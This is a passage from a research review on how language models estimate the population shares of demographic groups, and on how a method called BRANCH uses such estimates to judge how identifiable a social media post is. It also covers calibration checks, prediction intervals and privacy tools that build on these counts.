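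The training helped with some of the simplest questions. When the models stated probabilities for drug use given one condition, Llama improved on 6 of 10 tasks and Mistral on 3. Results on the health survey were mixed, and Mistral got worse on more tasks than it improved on. With several conditions, neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks from either survey.

Learning statistics this way is hard for a model because it has to work out the shares from individual cases, and there are few cases for each combination of traits. If 2,500 people were spread evenly over ten age bands, two sexes and five levels of education, each combination would have only 25 people. Plečko and colleagues avoided training on the percentages because they wanted to know whether models learn distributions from ordinary text.

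Training on published percentages is the more obvious choice for someone who only wants accurate estimates. Imam trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million sets of published results for groups in about 40 European countries. The model receives the national figure, which is its estimate if it makes no adjustment, and learns to predict how far each group departs from that figure.

Imam tested the model on 278 questions that were not in its training data, though almost all came from surveys whose other questions were. The comparison was a simple statistical model that took the national figure and added each group's usual difference from it.

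| | Error (total variation distance) |
|---|---|
| National figure for every group | 0.0556 |
| Simple statistical model | 0.0509 |
| Trained language model | 0.0449 |

The trained model's error was 19% lower than the national figure's and 12% lower than the statistical model's. An earlier version, trained on less data, had an error of 0.0537, which was higher than the statistical model's. The gains seem to depend on having a lot of data about similar questions. On another set of questions with new wording, the Claude models, which had no such training, were more accurate than Imam's model, with errors of 0.0331 and 0.0369 against 0.0468.

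The adjustments can also increase the error on unfamiliar subjects. On a survey by a public transport operator, an earlier model's adjustments raised the error from 0.0513 for the unadjusted figure to 0.0624. Imam added a rule that returns the unadjusted figure when the model's adjustments have not helped on other questions from the same survey, and this removed nearly all of the increase. Imam's company sells software based on the model. Neither the model nor its training data is public, so other researchers cannot reproduce these results exactly.

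Da Silva and colleagues trained models on national survey answers from Germany and Mexico. Training on Mexican answers brought the models' overall average closer to Mexico's but slightly lowered their overall score for representing groups within Mexico. This is unsurprising because a national average doesn't show how groups differ.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* reports a similar result for 22 questions. Training on survey data made the simulated answers nearly as varied as people's, but the trained models were no better at ranking the questions by their average answer. For almost every question, a statistical test still detected a difference between the simulated and real answers.

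Researchers can also correct a model's answers without retraining it. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, asked 15 models how different groups would answer survey questions, then fitted a regression that adjusts the models' percentages to be closer to the survey's. A model might estimate that 60% of a group trusts doctors a lot when the true figure is 25%, and the regression uses such pairs to correct new answers. This brought the models' answers 16.3% closer to the surveys on average, and one to ten known results could be enough to fit the correction.

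The regression uses only the model's number, not the question or the group, so it can correct a general tendency, such as answers that are too extreme, but it can't add a difference between groups that the model missed. Kambhatla and colleagues found that the correction improved the answers for some groups and made them worse for others.

A similar correction might help BRANCH, where errors in the same direction compound, but it would need a different measure of error. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted their regressions by minimizing squared errors in the shares themselves. Changing a rare trait's share from 0.5% to 3% barely changes the squared error, but it would make BRANCH's count six times as large.

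## Rare groups and thin training data

Zheng and colleagues noticed that models may underestimate the answer to a simple but very specific query, such as the percentage of people who are social media managers to a financial coach. They attribute this to training data that contains too little about such people. They give it as one cause of probability estimation errors, which they say account for about a third of BRANCH's wrong counts.

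The explanation combines two claims, that models underestimate how common rare groups are and that they do so because their training data contains little text about those groups. But a model might also overestimate a group that its training data barely covers, or underestimate one that it covers well.

Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much training text covers any group. Their closest test compared two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. With BRANCH, 53.48% of Llama 3.3's counts came within range of the reference answer, against 51.74% for Llama 3.1. The researchers concluded that newer training text had not improved the model's reasoning about probabilities, but the comparison doesn't show how much either model had learned about rare groups.

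### The direction of BRANCH's errors

If models usually underestimate the size of rare groups, most of BRANCH's wrong counts should be too low. More were too low than too high, by a small margin with o3-mini and a larger one with GPT-4o. When o3-mini's count was too low, it was typically off by a factor of 26, and when it was too high, by a factor of 29. For GPT-4o, the factors were 24 and 49.

These figures slightly support the claim, but they describe whole counts, which also include errors from selecting attributes and wording queries. So they can't show how the models estimated any single rare share.

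Range accuracy also misses some underestimates for rare groups. An estimate fails for being too low only if the true count is more than five times as large, and the smallest count a model can give is 1. So if five or fewer people match a description, no estimate can fail for being too low.

One estimate of that kind came from a post that named a business, "Townsbridge InfoTech", which narrows the count to one person. Zheng and colleagues had replaced identifying details with invented ones, so the model had presumably never seen any text about this business. With chain-of-thought prompting, it still assumed that 1 in 10,000 people use the name and arrived at a count of 250 instead of one.

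### Estimating a share that no text states

When the training data contains no figure for a group, a model might base its estimate on a related group, on how often people write about the group, or on a stereotype, or it might simply give a number that sounds suitably small. Any of these methods can produce an estimate that is too high or too low.

| Source of the estimate | Too low if | Too high if |
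|---|---|---|
| A related group | The trait is rarer in the related group | The trait is more common in the related group |
| How often text mentions the group | People write about the group less than its size would suggest | People write about it more than its size would suggest |
| A stereotype | The trait doesn't fit the stereotype | The trait fits the stereotype |
| A default small number | The true share is above the default | The true share is below the default |

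Suppose that 1 in 1,000 adults manages social media accounts for a living, and that 1 in 200 of those works for a financial coach. The correct share is 1 in 200,000. If a model uses the figure for all social media managers, its answer is 200 times too high. If its estimate is based on how little text there is about these people, it might answer 1 in 10 million, which is 50 times too low.

If a model uses the size of a broader group as its estimate for a rare group, the estimate will be too high, because the broader group also includes other people. If it uses the broader group's rate of some trait, the estimate can be too high or too low. For example, a model that uses the rate of back pain among all nurses for intensive care nurses will guess too low if intensive care nurses have more back pain than other nurses.

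A model that judged a group's size by how often it is mentioned would underestimate many obscure groups, which is the effect Zheng and colleagues describe. But people write a lot about some rare groups, and the model would overestimate those. It would put the share of astronauts too high, for example, because people write about them far more than about most occupations with equally few workers.

Stereotypes exaggerate differences. A model that associates engineering with men might estimate that 95% of a company's engineers are men when the true share is 85%. That is only slightly too high for men, but it implies that 5% of the engineers are women instead of 15%, so a woman in that job would seem three times easier to identify than she is.

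Scarce text about a group is therefore a reason to expect larger errors, but not to expect underestimates unless the model relies mainly on how often the group is mentioned and people write about it less than its size would suggest.

### Counting mentions in training text

Researchers have tested the link between the amount of training text and accuracy most thoroughly for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions, such as which city Dante was born in, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer (Dante and Florence). The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

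The researchers found that people given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. They also removed all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the dataset, and trained a smaller model on the rest. Compared with a model trained on the full dataset, it did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the amount of relevant text affects accuracy.

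Whether a model answers a question correctly depends most on how many documents mention the subject and the answer together. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly. This suggests that a model could train on plenty of text about nurses and plenty about hip injuries without learning how many nurses have hip injuries. Training on a different dataset might not help, since Kandpal and colleagues found that the five they compared were thin on much the same subjects.

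However, a wrong birthplace is neither too high nor too low, so the experiment can't show whether a model would overestimate or underestimate a share. Unlike a birthplace, an unfamiliar share can also be worked out from other figures the model has learned, which is the idea behind BRANCH.

How often people write about something can also differ from how often it occurs. In *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found that models handle medical jargon better when it appears more often in their training text. But many terms that doctors use frequently in their notes rarely appear in that text. A model that relied on mentions alone would estimate that some common things are rare.

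Studies of disease compare mentions with real numbers more directly. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) tests how models represent the prevalence of diseases in different demographic groups. It compares the associations in The Pile, a large collection of training text, with the models' outputs and with actual prevalence in the United States. The discrepancies it reports are evidence that biased text can go along with a distorted picture of who has a disease, but not that models always underestimate the size of rare groups.

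*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) gives examples of both exaggeration and neglect. The researchers counted how often online text mentions a racial or ethnic group within 100 words of a disease. They compared these counts with actual rates of the disease and with the patients GPT-4 described when asked to write a case of the disease.

For several diseases, including high blood pressure, HIV/AIDS and lupus, GPT-4 over-represented groups by even more than the text did. Hispanic people appeared too rarely in the text for nearly all the diseases. The gap was especially large for tuberculosis, where they appeared much less often than either the real rates or GPT-4's cases would suggest. If scarce mentions led directly to low estimates, GPT-4 should also have described few Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, so it must have used other information, perhaps a stereotype or published rates.

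In this test, GPT-4 wrote about individual patients and did not state any percentages. Its training data is not public, so the online text is only a stand-in for it.

A smaller comparison also suggests that models don't simply copy frequencies. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines a language model for medical text. In the text used for comparison, "compliance" was more common for Black patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for them. The model's difference was in the opposite direction to the text's in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. These are word probabilities, though, and a model might treat population shares differently.

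Plečko and colleagues tested whether models did better on questions they might have seen in training. They could not search the training data, so they used entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. If a model has memorised a question and its answer, it should put nearly all its probability on one option, so the entropy should be close to 0. If it gave all 22 options equal probability, the entropy would be about 4.5. Memorised questions should therefore have low entropy and high scores, but Plečko and colleagues found no relation between entropy and score in Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) or Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

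This is evidence against the models having memorised the exact questions, but it is much weaker evidence about thin data, because neither the entropy nor the score shows how much text about a group was in the training data. A model can learn about a group from many passages without ever seeing the survey question, and it can also be confident because of a stereotype.

In the training experiments described earlier, Plečko and colleagues' stories contained traits in the right proportions but did not improve the models' estimates for groups with several conditions. Imam's model did outperform a simple statistical method, but only after training on a larger set of published results. More text may help most when it states the figures, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

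Scarce text probably makes estimates less reliable, but none of these studies both measured the amount of text about each group and asked a model for the group's share. A better test would compare groups of the same size that differ in how much people write about them, such as astronauts and an equally rare but obscure occupation. If scarce text makes estimates too low, models should give a lower share for the obscure occupation. If rarity itself is the problem, the estimates should be similar.

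### Populations added up from individual people

In other studies, researchers have a model label or invent people one at a time, then add up the results to get population shares. This shows whether small groups' shares come out smaller or larger than they really are, but a model might give a different answer if asked for the percentage directly, as in BRANCH.

In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) had models infer the ethnic or religious group of voters in six countries from their names and regions, then compared each group's estimated share with census or other official figures. The table gives the range of estimates from five models.

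| | Official share | Models' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sikhs in India | 1.7% | 2.2% to 3.6% |
| Christians in India | 2.3% | 0.8% to 2.1% |
| Buddhists in India | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Rai in Nepal | 2.3% | 3.1% to 3.5% |
| Yezidis in Armenia | 1.2% | 0.0% to 1.0% |
| Aymara in Chile | 0.7% | 1.0% to 2.0% |
| Indigenous people in Costa Rica | 2.4% | 0.0% to 0.4% |

Models overestimate small groups about as often as they underestimate them. Dasanaike's results include 65 estimates from five models for 13 named groups with an official share below 3%. Of these, 31 are too low, 30 are too high and 4 match the official figure. Some of the smaller gaps between the estimates and the official figures may not be errors, since voter rolls list registered adults and a census usually counts everyone.

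The direction depends on two kinds of mistake. Let p be the group's true share, h the fraction of its members whom the model labels correctly, and f the fraction of everyone else whom it labels as members by mistake. The total share is then

estimated share = h × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of a group that makes up 1.7% of the population, and wrongly adds 1% of everyone else. The estimate is 0.9 × 1.7% + 0.01 × 98.3%, or about 2.5%, which is almost one and a half times the true share. A low rate of false labels can inflate the estimate this much because the rest of the population is so much larger than the group. Mistakes like this may explain the high figures for Sikhs, since many Hindus also have names such as Singh.

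Models underestimate a group's share if its names aren't distinctive. Many Indigenous Costa Ricans have Spanish names, so the models missed nearly all of them. Choosing one label per person makes this worse. If 10% of the people with a certain name belong to a minority, the best guess for each of them is still the majority, so the 10% are counted as majority too. Dasanaike thinks models may similarly assign people with ambiguous names to the largest groups. All five models overestimated the Baganda, Uganda's largest ethnic group, at 19.8% to 31.9%, compared with an official share of 16.5%.

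More reasoning can strengthen this tendency. In a test on American voters, a quarter of the sample was White, but GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of the sample as White at a high reasoning setting. Its accuracy was 33%, compared with 73% with reasoning off.

Thin training data is a poor explanation for some of these results. India's religious shares are widely published, so a model asked directly for the percentage of Sikhs would probably do better than one estimating it by adding up names. In Chile, the models overestimated the Aymara share and underestimated the Mapuche share, although the Mapuche are about 14 times as numerous and probably appear in more text. Gemini 3.0 Flash came close to the correct share of Yezidis, while three other models found none. Text that links names to Yezidis therefore probably exists, and the models may differ in how well they learned or used it.

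Models can also under-represent a group when they generate people from scratch. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both generated too few people without health coverage. The prompt gave them 14 questions and the possible answers, but no percentages. Health insurance was the least accurate of the 14. Gemini generated too many people with employer plans, and GPT too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

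The models produced too few uninsured people, which fits the claim that small groups' shares come out too low, but scarce training text is probably not the cause. Official statistics routinely cover insurance, and the researchers could check their results against published rates even for small areas. The models may have learned the rates and still failed to produce people in the right proportions.

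The models generated records in batches of 75 people, which may have contributed because one person made up 1.3% of a batch. A trait that occurs in 0.3% of the population should appear in fewer than one batch in four. A model that included one such person in every batch to add variety would make the share more than four times too high, while a model that wrote only typical people would make it zero. Neither result would show what percentage the model would give if asked.

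When models imitate members of a particular group, they often seem to give them traits from other groups. According to *Necessary for What?* (2026), models made groups look more alike than they are, most of all religious and ethnic groups. The models preserved differences in circumstances better than differences in attitudes, some of which vanished or reversed. Such a model would underestimate a trait's share in groups where it is unusually common and overestimate it in groups where it is unusually rare.

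The errors can also differ between models for the same pair of groups. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four models simulated people with mental health symptoms. In the real population, Black adults' average score was 0.33 points above White adults'. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 put it about 0.2 points above, but Gemini 3 Flash put it 0.39 points below and GLM-4.7 put it 0.56 points below. This suggests that a correction developed for one model could make another model's estimates worse, although these are symptom scores, not population shares.

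Synthetic data can include very small groups if the shares come from official statistics. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million fictional Korean personas that Nvidia released. A statistical model chose each persona's sex, age and region, and a language model only wrote the descriptions. The smallest of the 204 combinations of sex, age band and province had 246 personas.

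That smallest group is about 0.025% of the dataset. A language model writing 75 people at a time would need to include someone from it in only one batch out of every 54, which is hard if it doesn't keep track of earlier batches. The language model didn't choose the shares in the Korean data, so the data isn't evidence of how well a language model estimates rare groups. But it illustrates an easy way to avoid the problem when official figures exist, which is to take the shares from them.

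Song and Hong also found that the measured error depends on which official figures are used. The share of any group formed by combining the 204 differed by at most 0.56 percentage points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals, and by at most 1.81 points from the April 2026 resident register. The dataset was the same in both comparisons, but the official population had changed and the two sources count different people. Researchers therefore have to check that a reference figure describes the same population at the same time before they call an estimate for a rare group too low.

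### Human estimates of small groups

People tend to overestimate the size of minorities. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026) investigates this for racial diversity in the United States. Respondents estimated the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country. The researchers compared these estimates with census survey data and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a set margin of the official figure.

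A margin of this kind can hide underestimates of small groups, much as BRANCH's scoring does. Suppose the margin is five percentage points and 3% of a neighbourhood's residents are people of colour. An answer of 0% counts as correct, while an answer of 9% counts as an overestimate. Even with no margin, an estimate of a 3% group can be at most three points too low but up to 97 points too high. This asymmetry may explain some of the tendency to overestimate small groups.

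Uncertainty is another possible reason. Someone who isn't sure of a number may choose one between what they believe and a more ordinary-looking value, as MacGregor and Armstrong suspected people do with extreme quantities. One way to model this uses odds, the share of people with a trait divided by the share without it. If a person gives equal weight to the true odds and to even odds on a log scale, their answer has the square root of the true odds:

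estimated odds = √(true odds)

| True share | Estimated share | Estimate divided by true share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 31 |

In this model, the rarer the group, the larger the overestimate as a multiple of the true share. Estimates for common traits are slightly too low. A person whose estimates leaned towards 5% instead of 50% would overestimate groups below 5% and underestimate those above it.

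If language models behaved the same way, their estimates for rare groups would be too high, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues suggest. Some evidence suggests this happens. Renda and colleagues found that models tended to overestimate unpublished statistics, and Shah and colleagues found that models' population estimates tended towards a typical size for the kind of area. The guess of 1 in 10,000 for the invented business name also fits this pattern.

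However, reasoning models in Kamath and colleagues' experiment rarely gave answers in the middle of the scale, whereas hedging would move answers towards it. None of these experiments focused on the sizes of rare groups, so they are only partly comparable. For a direct comparison, researchers could ask models and people to estimate the sizes of the same groups, from very common to very rare, and divide each estimate by the official share.

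Without such a test, adjusting BRANCH's estimates for rare groups would be risky. A tool that raised every small share to correct for supposed underestimates would also raise those that were already too high, making people with unusual traits seem even harder to identify than they are.

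## Warning signs and use in privacy software

Someone who checks a post with BRANCH has no reference answer to compare the count with, so a privacy tool needs another way to recognise a bad estimate. It could run the model several times and see whether the counts agree, or ask the model how confident it is.

### Running the estimate five times

Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH with GPT-4o five times on the Reddit posts in their test set. GPT-4o's output is partly random, so the selected attributes, queries and answers can differ between runs. For each post, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the five counts divided by their mean.

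Suppose five runs on the invented nurse's post give counts of 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300. The mean is 1,100, the standard deviation is 141, and the coefficient is 0.13. If one run leaves out night work, the counts might be 950, 1,000, 1,056, 1,100 and 3,520, and the coefficient rises to 0.65.

The table shows how often the estimate came within a factor of five of the reference answer when the runs agreed (low variation) and when they didn't (high variation).

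| | Runs agreed | Runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the whole process | 86.08% | 48.61% |
| Repeating only the answers to the queries | 71.28% | 63.16% |

Repeating only the answers leaves all five runs with the same attributes, dependence decisions and queries. A mistake in any of these affects every run, so the counts can agree and all be wrong. The much larger gap in the first row suggests that the most informative variation comes from the early steps, before the model estimates any shares. The eight-point gap in the second row is small enough to be due to chance.

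The percentages in the first row are consistent with a split of 79 reference answers where the runs agreed and 72 where they disagreed. If that split is right, 48 of the 151 counts were wrong, and disagreement between full runs would have flagged 37 of them. It would also have flagged 35 of the 103 correct counts, so almost half of the warnings would have been false alarms. Repeating only the answers would have caught 21 of the 48 wrong counts.

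In the first version of the paper, repeating only the answers gave a wider gap, 75.56% against 51.72%. That test used 31 posts and a different measure, based on the variance of the individual shares, so the two results are hard to compare.

Disagreement seems to be a sign of many of the most dangerous errors. Variation was high for 83.33% of overestimates when fewer than ten people matched the description, but BRANCH made only about eight such errors with each model, so this percentage is based on very few cases.

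The coefficient of variation is also more sensitive to high counts than to low ones. If four runs give 1,056 and the fifth gives a count 100 times too high, the coefficient is 1.90, but if the fifth is 100 times too low, it is only 0.49. A run that wrongly gives a count of 1 is therefore harder to notice than an equally large error in the other direction. The standard deviation of the logarithms would be the same for both errors.

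### Errors that repeat

Agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy when a model tends to make the same mistake every time. If all five runs applied the general population's 10% rate of social anxiety to the autistic writer's post, their counts would agree but all be too low.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated mistakes on trivia and science questions. The researchers had models answer each question once with their most likely answer and 15 more times with some randomness. They counted a self-consistent error when all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

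The researchers then tested methods for detecting errors. They scored each method by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. A method based on disagreement between answers scored from 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied from answer to answer, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This is almost inevitable, because self-consistent errors involve no disagreement.

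Running BRANCH with models from different companies might expose mistakes that five runs of GPT-4o would not. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 made a self-consistent error. But models can share errors too. On the Dutch statistics benchmark, all four models chose wrong conditions for the same questions. Population shares also differ from trivia answers because two models' estimates can both be far too low without being the same number.

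Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, can also make runs agree without making them more accurate. At zero, runs are nearly identical, but in the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues found that setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero lowered BRANCH's range accuracy by 5.41 percentage points.

### Prediction intervals

Instead of a single count with a warning, a tool could show a range. Zheng and colleagues built prediction intervals from the mean and standard deviation of five full runs:

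interval = from mean − 2 × standard deviation (but at least 1) to mean + 2 × standard deviation

In the first version of the paper, these intervals contained 91.89% of the reference answers for 31 posts. But their average width was 9.90 on the log scale, so the top of a typical interval was about a thousand times the bottom. Telling someone that between 5 and 5,000 people match their post would not help them much to decide whether to publish it.

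The formula accounts for much of this width. When the coefficient of variation is above 0.5, the formula gives a negative lower limit, which is replaced with 1. For the five nurse counts that include 3,520, the interval runs from 1 to 3,523, although four of the five runs were close to the true count. With five runs, the upper limit can be only about five times the mean, so an average width of a thousandfold implies that many intervals started at or near 1. Such an interval contains every reference answer below its upper limit, which makes high coverage easier. An interval calculated from the logarithms of the counts would probably be more useful.

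Zheng and colleagues also made intervals by repeating only the answers. They calculated a low and a high value for each share, then multiplied the low values together and the high values together. These intervals were much narrower, averaging 3.73 in width (a factor of 13), but contained only 60.81% of the reference answers. The method already allows for every share being too low or too high at once, so many of the misses probably come from mistakes in the steps that stayed fixed, or from errors that all five answers shared.

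The later version of the paper used all the Reddit posts in the test set and found similar interval widths, 11.00 for full runs and 3.80 for repeated answers. Repeated chain-of-thought runs gave even wider intervals, at 12.70.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence takes less compute than running BRANCH five times, and BRANCH already asks o3-mini for its confidence to decide which queries to simplify. But a confidence score comes from the same model as the estimate and can be wrong for the same reasons. Agreement between runs measures how much the model's estimates vary, whatever confidence it states. Each confidence score in BRANCH also applies to a single query, so every score can be high even when the model has left out an attribute.

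Renda and colleagues asked models for a probability distribution over each statistic in OpenEstimate, so a wide distribution meant low confidence. Wider distributions tended to have larger errors for the health survey, but width was not a reliable guide to error for job advertisements or company finances. The distributions were generally too narrow for the health and company data and too wide for the job advertisements.

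Models can be badly overconfident even when asked directly for a range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used estimation questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The correct answers were powers of ten. Across several small models from 2024 and 2025, intervals meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time.

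The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers built the intervals in the last column from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, instead of asking it for a range.

| Intended coverage | Intervals the model stated | Intervals from answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking the model for more certainty barely changed how often its stated intervals contained the true share. Intervals built from its answer probabilities did better, which suggests that the spread of its possible answers holds information missing from its stated range. Running the model several times is another way to measure that spread.

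Epstein and colleagues also corrected the stated intervals using 500 questions with known answers. They measured how far each known answer fell outside the model's interval, then widened new intervals by the amount that would have covered the intended percentage of the known answers. This brought coverage close to 99%. Zheng and colleagues' reference answers could be used to correct BRANCH's intervals in the same way, measuring distances on the log scale. But the coverage guarantee holds only on average, and only for posts like those used for the correction. If most of the known answers came from posts by students, for example, intervals could still miss too often for people with rare illnesses.

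### BRANCH in software that rewrites questions

One system already uses BRANCH-style counts without any of these checks. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) added a simplified version of these counts to PAPILLON, software that limits what people reveal to remote chatbots. A small model on the user's machine removes private details from a question, sends the result to a more powerful remote model, and uses the reply to answer the original question. Earlier work on PAPILLON measured how many explicit identifiers, such as names and email addresses, reached the remote model. Li and colleagues also wanted to account for combinations of ordinary facts.

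BRANCH takes many model calls per text, so a simplified version has a model sort the attributes into cumulative groups instead of deciding separately whether each pair is linked. In the prompt's example, the first group is New York City, woman and 25 years old, and the second adds software engineer. The method treats attributes added at the same stage as independent of each other, given the previous group.

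This saves work but can miss a link between attributes in the same group. The prompt puts basic facts such as location and gender in the first group, along with attributes that depend only on those facts. "Woman" and "nurse" could therefore both be in the first group, and ignoring the link between them lowers the count in the invented city from 1,056 to 612.

The software also stores its answers. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and reuses the answer to an earlier query if the similarity between the two queries' lists is at least 0.95, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Rewordings of one question can share an answer, but so might two questions that differ in one important word, such as the percentage of nurses who are men and the percentage who are women. Li and colleagues do not report how often the software reused a wrong answer.

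If there isn't enough information for an estimate, the software falls back on a population of 400 million, a figure for the number of English speakers. It then converts the count k into a score:

score = log₂(k) / log₂(400,000,000)

A count of 1 scores 0, 1,000 scores 0.35, 100,000 scores 0.58, and 400 million scores 1. Without the logarithm, 1,000 and 100,000 would both score almost 0. An error by a factor of five changes the logarithmic score by only 0.08, whatever the count.

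Li and colleagues improved the local models' instructions with an automatic method that rewarded good answers, well-formed questions and high anonymity scores. They used 166 real questions in which people disclosed facts about themselves, then tested the models on a separate set. The table shows the results before and after, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100. Leakage, which the method did not try to reduce, is the percentage of explicit identifiers that reached the remote model.

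| Local model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Anonymity before | Anonymity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 44.48 | 33.25 | 72.49 | 73.97 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 29.13 | 11.03 | 94.67 | 95.46 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.85 | 35.77 | 96.01 | 94.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.98 | 62.09 | 93.86 | 94.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.40 | 62.95 | 95.48 | 94.66 |
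| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 35.12 | 66.51 | 93.68 | 89.38 |

The anonymity scores barely changed for most models, even when leakage changed a lot. Li and colleagues suggest that many rewritten questions either no longer contained personal facts or contained facts the software could not estimate, so it used the full 400 million. They did not measure how often this happened. The smallest Llama model's lower score is some evidence that the measure responds when enough personal facts remain.

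The fallback treats a question containing a fact too unusual to estimate the same as a question with no personal facts, though only the second should get a high score. Someone whose illness appears in no survey could therefore receive the same score as someone who revealed nothing. Rewarding high scores might even favour rewrites that make a fact hard to estimate over rewrites that remove it.

A high average can also hide individual failures. If a model scores 100 on 19 of 20 questions and 0 on the last, which describes exactly one person, its average is still 95.

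Li and colleagues checked whether questions with more explicit identifiers tended to get lower counts, and found a moderate correlation of −0.40. They point out that the way the software calculates the count makes such a correlation likely, so it doesn't show that the counts are accurate. They did not compare the estimates with real population statistics, which they describe as a more serious problem than the independence assumption.

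### When low counts are not cautious

Li and colleagues accept that assuming independence can make counts too low, on the grounds that this errs on the side of privacy. That preference is reasonable if a count that is too high exposes someone and one that is too low only makes them edit a sentence. BRANCH's counts are too high 12.17% of the time with either GPT-4o or o3-mini, compared with an average of 28.48% for chain-of-thought prompting. But these rates come from the full method, and the simplified version's rates could differ.

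Assuming independence also makes some estimates too high, as with the 70-year-old night porter. A tool that assumed independence and warned users when fewer than 500 people matched would not warn him, because it would estimate 2,000 matches instead of 200. It would warn the night-shift nurse unnecessarily, because it would estimate 102 matches instead of 1,056.

*RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that anonymise text, gives the similar real-world example of a 30-year-old female chief executive, who is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one. Multiplying the separate shares for age, sex and job would miss much of that difference. The benchmark builds its texts from real demographic data, so researchers can calculate how identifiable the person in each text is. Li and colleagues' estimates lack a check against real statistics, which texts like these could provide.

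Other parts of the software also push counts upwards. Its prompt leaves out facts that official statistics are unlikely to cover, and the fallback raises the count to the maximum. The model that finds personal facts identified about 79% of those in a set of test texts before its prompt was improved, and each missed fact can only raise the count.

Software that rewrites text compares two versions of the same question, so an error that affects both equally cancels. The error changes, however, if the rewrite removes one of two linked facts. Removing night work from the nurse's description raises the true count from 1,056 to 3,520, a factor of 3.3. If the software treats all her traits as independent, its count rises from 102 to 2,040, a factor of 20, which would greatly overstate how much privacy she gains.

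A better way to be cautious is to estimate the count accurately and set a higher threshold for warnings. If a missed warning is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a tool should warn whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the true count is below the safe minimum. This requires a reliable estimate of uncertainty, so agreement between runs matters more than a tendency to guess low.

### The cost of false alarms

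False alarms can do more harm than prompting a few unnecessary edits. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes three of BRANCH's four authors, asked 44 Reddit users to imagine how people would react to such estimates. Each participant read three comic strips and wrote an ending for each. In one, Emma wants advice about an ex-partner who is harassing her, but worries that he will recognise her post.

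In 98 of the 132 responses, the estimate made the character more aware of the risk. Of those 98, 63 described negative feelings such as anxiety, and in 11 of these the character considered severe self-censorship, including not posting at all. A count that is far too low could lead someone like Emma to lose access to help. But 79 of the 132 stories ended with the character avoiding identification, and most participants described moderate edits that kept the point of the post.

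Repeated false alarms could also make users ignore the tool. In 32 responses, the character questioned the tool's assessment, often because it was unclear how the tool had reached it. Krsek and colleagues recommend explaining how the tool calculated the number and how someone might use the disclosed facts, and suggesting edits that preserve the post's purpose. BRANCH's written queries could supply part of that explanation, including which detail lowers the count most.

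Participants were reacting to imagined situations, and the study did not compare accurate estimates with inaccurate ones, so it can't show how often a false alarm would stop someone from posting. Even a correct count can mislead people. One participant saw an estimate that only 20 people matched a post and took it to mean 1 in every 20 people worldwide, which would be hundreds of millions. The participant wrote that the character would feel relieved.
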